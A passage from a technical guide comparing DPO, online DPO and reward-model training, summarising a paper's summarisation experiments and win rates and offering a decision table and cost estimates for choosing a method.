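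Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that losses like DPO's do not regularise the policy as well as they could. Raheja and Pochhi describe a related theoretical result that, to be sure of finding the best policy, DPO needs data covering everything the policy might come to write, whereas reinforcement learning only needs data covering what the best policy would write. One remedy is to run DPO in rounds, with fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers each time. This avoids training a reward model but not the cost of labelling.

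### When judging is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, argues for keeping the reward model, even though a reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain any preference information that the comparisons lack. DPO should therefore do just as well without one. The paper proves that the two approaches lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards.

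In practice they did not. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model, using the same comparisons of summaries. They then ran a round of online DPO, in which the reward model picked the best and worst of 25 new summaries for each prompt. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
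|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the demonstrations-only policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved the results without any new human labels. The researchers think this is because recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under this simple reward model. In support of this, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples caused the improvement.

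If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and it did in both cases tested. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other case, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Judging accurately by this score requires having the reference, and a model that had it could simply output it as the summary. Online DPO scored 0.352 and ordinary DPO scored 0.354.

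The experiments used small models on one kind of task, and a single round of online DPO shows little about how much optimisation the reward model could take before becoming unreliable. They are good evidence that a sound reward model can get more out of the same comparisons, but they do not support training on a reward model that has failed its tests.

### Choosing what to use

The developer can start at the top of this table and move down only when the cheaper option fails.

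| What the developer finds | What to use |
|---|---|
| An instruction works, and the developer controls the prompt | The prompt |
| An instruction works, but its effect fades or users can override it | Demonstrations written by the prompted model and corrected by people |
| No instruction works, but skilled people can write good answers | Their demonstrations, including reasons if the behaviour has to carry over to new situations |
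| Demonstrations leave faults that raters reliably notice | DPO on comparisons of the current policy's answers |
| DPO levels off too early, and judging is clearly easier than writing | A new or repaired reward model |

The last two options depend on raters who can spot planted errors and mostly agree with each other. Without such raters, a model trained with DPO will learn the same mistakes as a reward model would, and the developer should stay with the prompt or expert demonstrations.

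For DPO, a β of 0.1 is a safer first choice than 0.01. The shop should save ten evenly spaced checkpoints during the first pass through the data, since quality may peak early. At the earlier prices, comparing all ten checkpoints with the starting policy on 200 prompts each would cost up to $12,000.

The shop can test whether a reward model is worth another try by training one on the comparisons it already has and repeating the earlier best-of-n experiment. Running the experiment on 200 prompts, with 16 replies to each from the DPO policy, would cost up to $1,200. If raters prefer the replies the reward model selects about half the time, the reward model adds nothing to what the policy learned from DPO. If they prefer them two-thirds of the time, the comparisons still contain information the policy has not learned, and it is reasonable to return to the reward model once it passes the audit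 that the old one failed.
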